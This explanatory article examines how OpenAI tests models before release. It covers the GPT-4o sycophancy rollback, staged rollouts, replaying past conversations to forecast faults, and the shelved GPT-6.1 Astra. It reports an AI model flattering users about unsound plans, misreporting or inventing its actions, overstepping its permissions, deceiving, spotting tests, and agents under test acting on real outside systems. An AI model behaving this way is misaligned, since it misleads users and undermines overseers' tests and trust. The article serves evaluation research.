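The new version is better by the company's measure, and a trial ten times as large would only make that conclusion look more certain. The people who got the worst advice are also the most pleased with it, at least until they see its results, such as the café closing.

A thumbs-up accurately records that a user pressed a button, but it isn't a valid measure of whether the advice was good. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make the same criticism of using safety drivers' takeovers to compare driverless cars.

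A dedicated test would have kept the facts fixed and changed only what the user seemed to want to hear. For example, testers could collect several hundred plans and have people decide, without seeing any of the model's answers, which ones are unsound. They could then present each unsound plan twice, once from a user who loves the idea and once from a user who has doubts:

flattery = share endorsed when the user is keen − share endorsed when the user is doubtful

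If the old version endorses 15% of unsound plans from keen users and 10% from doubtful ones, it scores 5 points. If the new version endorses 40% and 12%, it scores 28, and its makers can weigh that increase against the good ratings. They would also need to look at the two percentages separately, because a chatbot that endorsed every user's plan would score zero.

A test like this uses single messages, so it would miss flattery that builds up over weeks. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Still, even a crude version of the test would probably have been more useful than another week of thumbs-up data.

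### From a small trial to everyone in two days

The rollout and withdrawal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began giving the update to all users, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it was clear to the company that the model's behaviour was not what it had intended.
- Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
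- On Monday, they began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because a hurried switch could have caused new problems.

In a *staged release*, the developer would have paused between the small trial and the full rollout. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a staged release for changes to a model's instructions. The developer applies the change to 5% to 10% of traffic, watches response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and restores the old version if the results get worse.

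A small first stage is good at catching faults that are common, appear quickly and show up in the measures the developer is watching. If an update makes one conversation in 50 crash, a few thousand conversations will show it. But a small stage can miss rare faults, just as a few million miles of driving without a fatal crash are too few to estimate how often fatal crashes happen. It can also miss harm that takes months to develop and faults that users like.

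OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy in its trial, and that was probably a bigger problem than the trial's size. The sycophancy was common enough that the company recognised it within two days of the full release, so a moderately large trial must have contained plenty of it. After the release, OpenAI looked at a wider range of evidence and thanked the people who had spoken up.

What staging would have done is limit the damage:

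total harm ≈ users reached × time until withdrawal × rate of harm

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them that weekend, about 25 million people could have used it. A staged release and a quick rollback reduce how many people use an update and for how long. They don't improve the model, and they can't help someone who has already quit a job on the chatbot's advice.

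A fast rollback is therefore evidence that a company can respond to a fault once it has noticed one. An update may stay in place only because the measures the developer was watching didn't fall, so staying in place doesn't show that it succeeded. OpenAI described the restored version of GPT-4o as more balanced, but it apparently had no launch test for sycophancy when it released that version either.

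### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking a release on testers' impressions alone if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small changes that it would previously have released without notice.

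Outsiders can't easily check these promises about judgement. A later change is easier to assess because it produces forecasts that can turn out to be wrong.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now tests a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one:

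1. Software takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another language model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A separate automatic audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed.
4. The share of replies with each fault becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare.

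The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data for this purpose, and they exclude business customers and anything with an attached file. Otherwise they are an ordinary sample, whereas OpenAI's older tests use conversations on which earlier models had done badly. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 documentation that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic. Hard cases help find weaknesses, but a model can improve on them while getting worse in everyday use.

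The researchers studied three model updates. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half as much again, or fell by a similar factor. Replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests in seven. The forecasts of how often a fault would occur were less dependable, as these examples from GPT-5.4 show:

| Faults per 100,000 replies | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
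|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Uses the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the top row is impressive, because the rate tripled and the forecast was within 5% of it. But the forecasts were too low for emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, the two categories closest to the problems of April 2025. Assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate for both. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than that assumption, though they did better where the rates really changed.

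Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the live product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for the calculator fault. This is encouraging but has not yet been shown on a new release. The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards using an improved method, before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The first forecasts were not clearly better than estimates from the older tests (p = 0.13).

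With this method, testers of the GPT-4o update would not have had to guess which conversations might bring out flattery. Someone would still have had to count the flattery, and the list of 20 faults has no entry for plain flattery. The automatic audit might have picked it up. In a test on past data, the audit found the calculator fault, the one significant new kind of misbehaviour in the period, but one success is little evidence of how many others it would miss. Each replay also covers just one reply, so it can't show a user and a chatbot encouraging each other over an evening. The researchers tried longer simulations and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

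Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would misbehave more. They were right in about 64% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI also builds tests from its models' failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused the model's use inside the company and turned the incidents into test cases. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

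### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the company's reasons. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

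The 2026 decision looks like the opposite of the GPT-4o decision, but the evidence was different. In 2025 the measurements were good and only the testers were uneasy, whereas the 2026 model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI has kept its promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a release. This case didn't test its harder promise to stop a release on testers' impressions alone when the measurements look good.

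Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved in being less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence and overstepping are closely related in an agent, and users in a small trial might well have preferred the model that finished the job without asking. If so, a decision based on ratings would again have favoured release.

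Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its standard for release was right, because reports did not name the two evaluations and a model that is never released leaves no record of public use to compare with the test results. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

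### Models that can tell a test from real use

Internal tests can support decisions like these only if the model behaves in them roughly as it will in use. Some models now recognise tests from clues such as prompts that look like exam questions or files that are tidier than those in a real office. A model that detects a test may give the responses the tester seems to want. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced some tests of *alignment* (whether a model behaves as its makers intend).

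How often a model appears to recognize that it is being tested depends on how researchers measure it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every set of conventional tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. When it wasn't asked, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated far less often, in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones, all within a factor of 2.6.

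Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the earlier GPT-5 showed signs of recognising alignment tests 14% of the time, enough that the testers couldn't rule out that it behaved better in their tests than it would in use. Figures from written reasoning are best read as minimums because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate is probably rising. In its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that it did release, OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

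*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes one of the few direct comparisons of how models behave in tests and in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models did in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they think someone is watching.

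The reason seems to be that the models often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that they were supposed to respect the warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they assumed the warning was a trick to see whether they would follow malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result means that testers can't correct for models recognising a test by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the score.

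OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as one of three methods, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures.

### Realism when the system can act

More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, but they can do harm when the system under test is an agent. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems. One incident, targeting the AI platform Hugging Face, involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The people who ran the outside systems had not agreed to take part in a test, whereas the European rules for real-world testing require participants' consent.

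Williams and colleagues tried to keep the realism without the risk, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the new model tried to use a tool, a second language model, the simulator, generated the response the tool would probably have given. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a store of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then gave a third model a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. The third model was GPT-5.4, however, and OpenAI has warned that the next generation of models may be able to identify a simulated setting that the current one mistakes for real.
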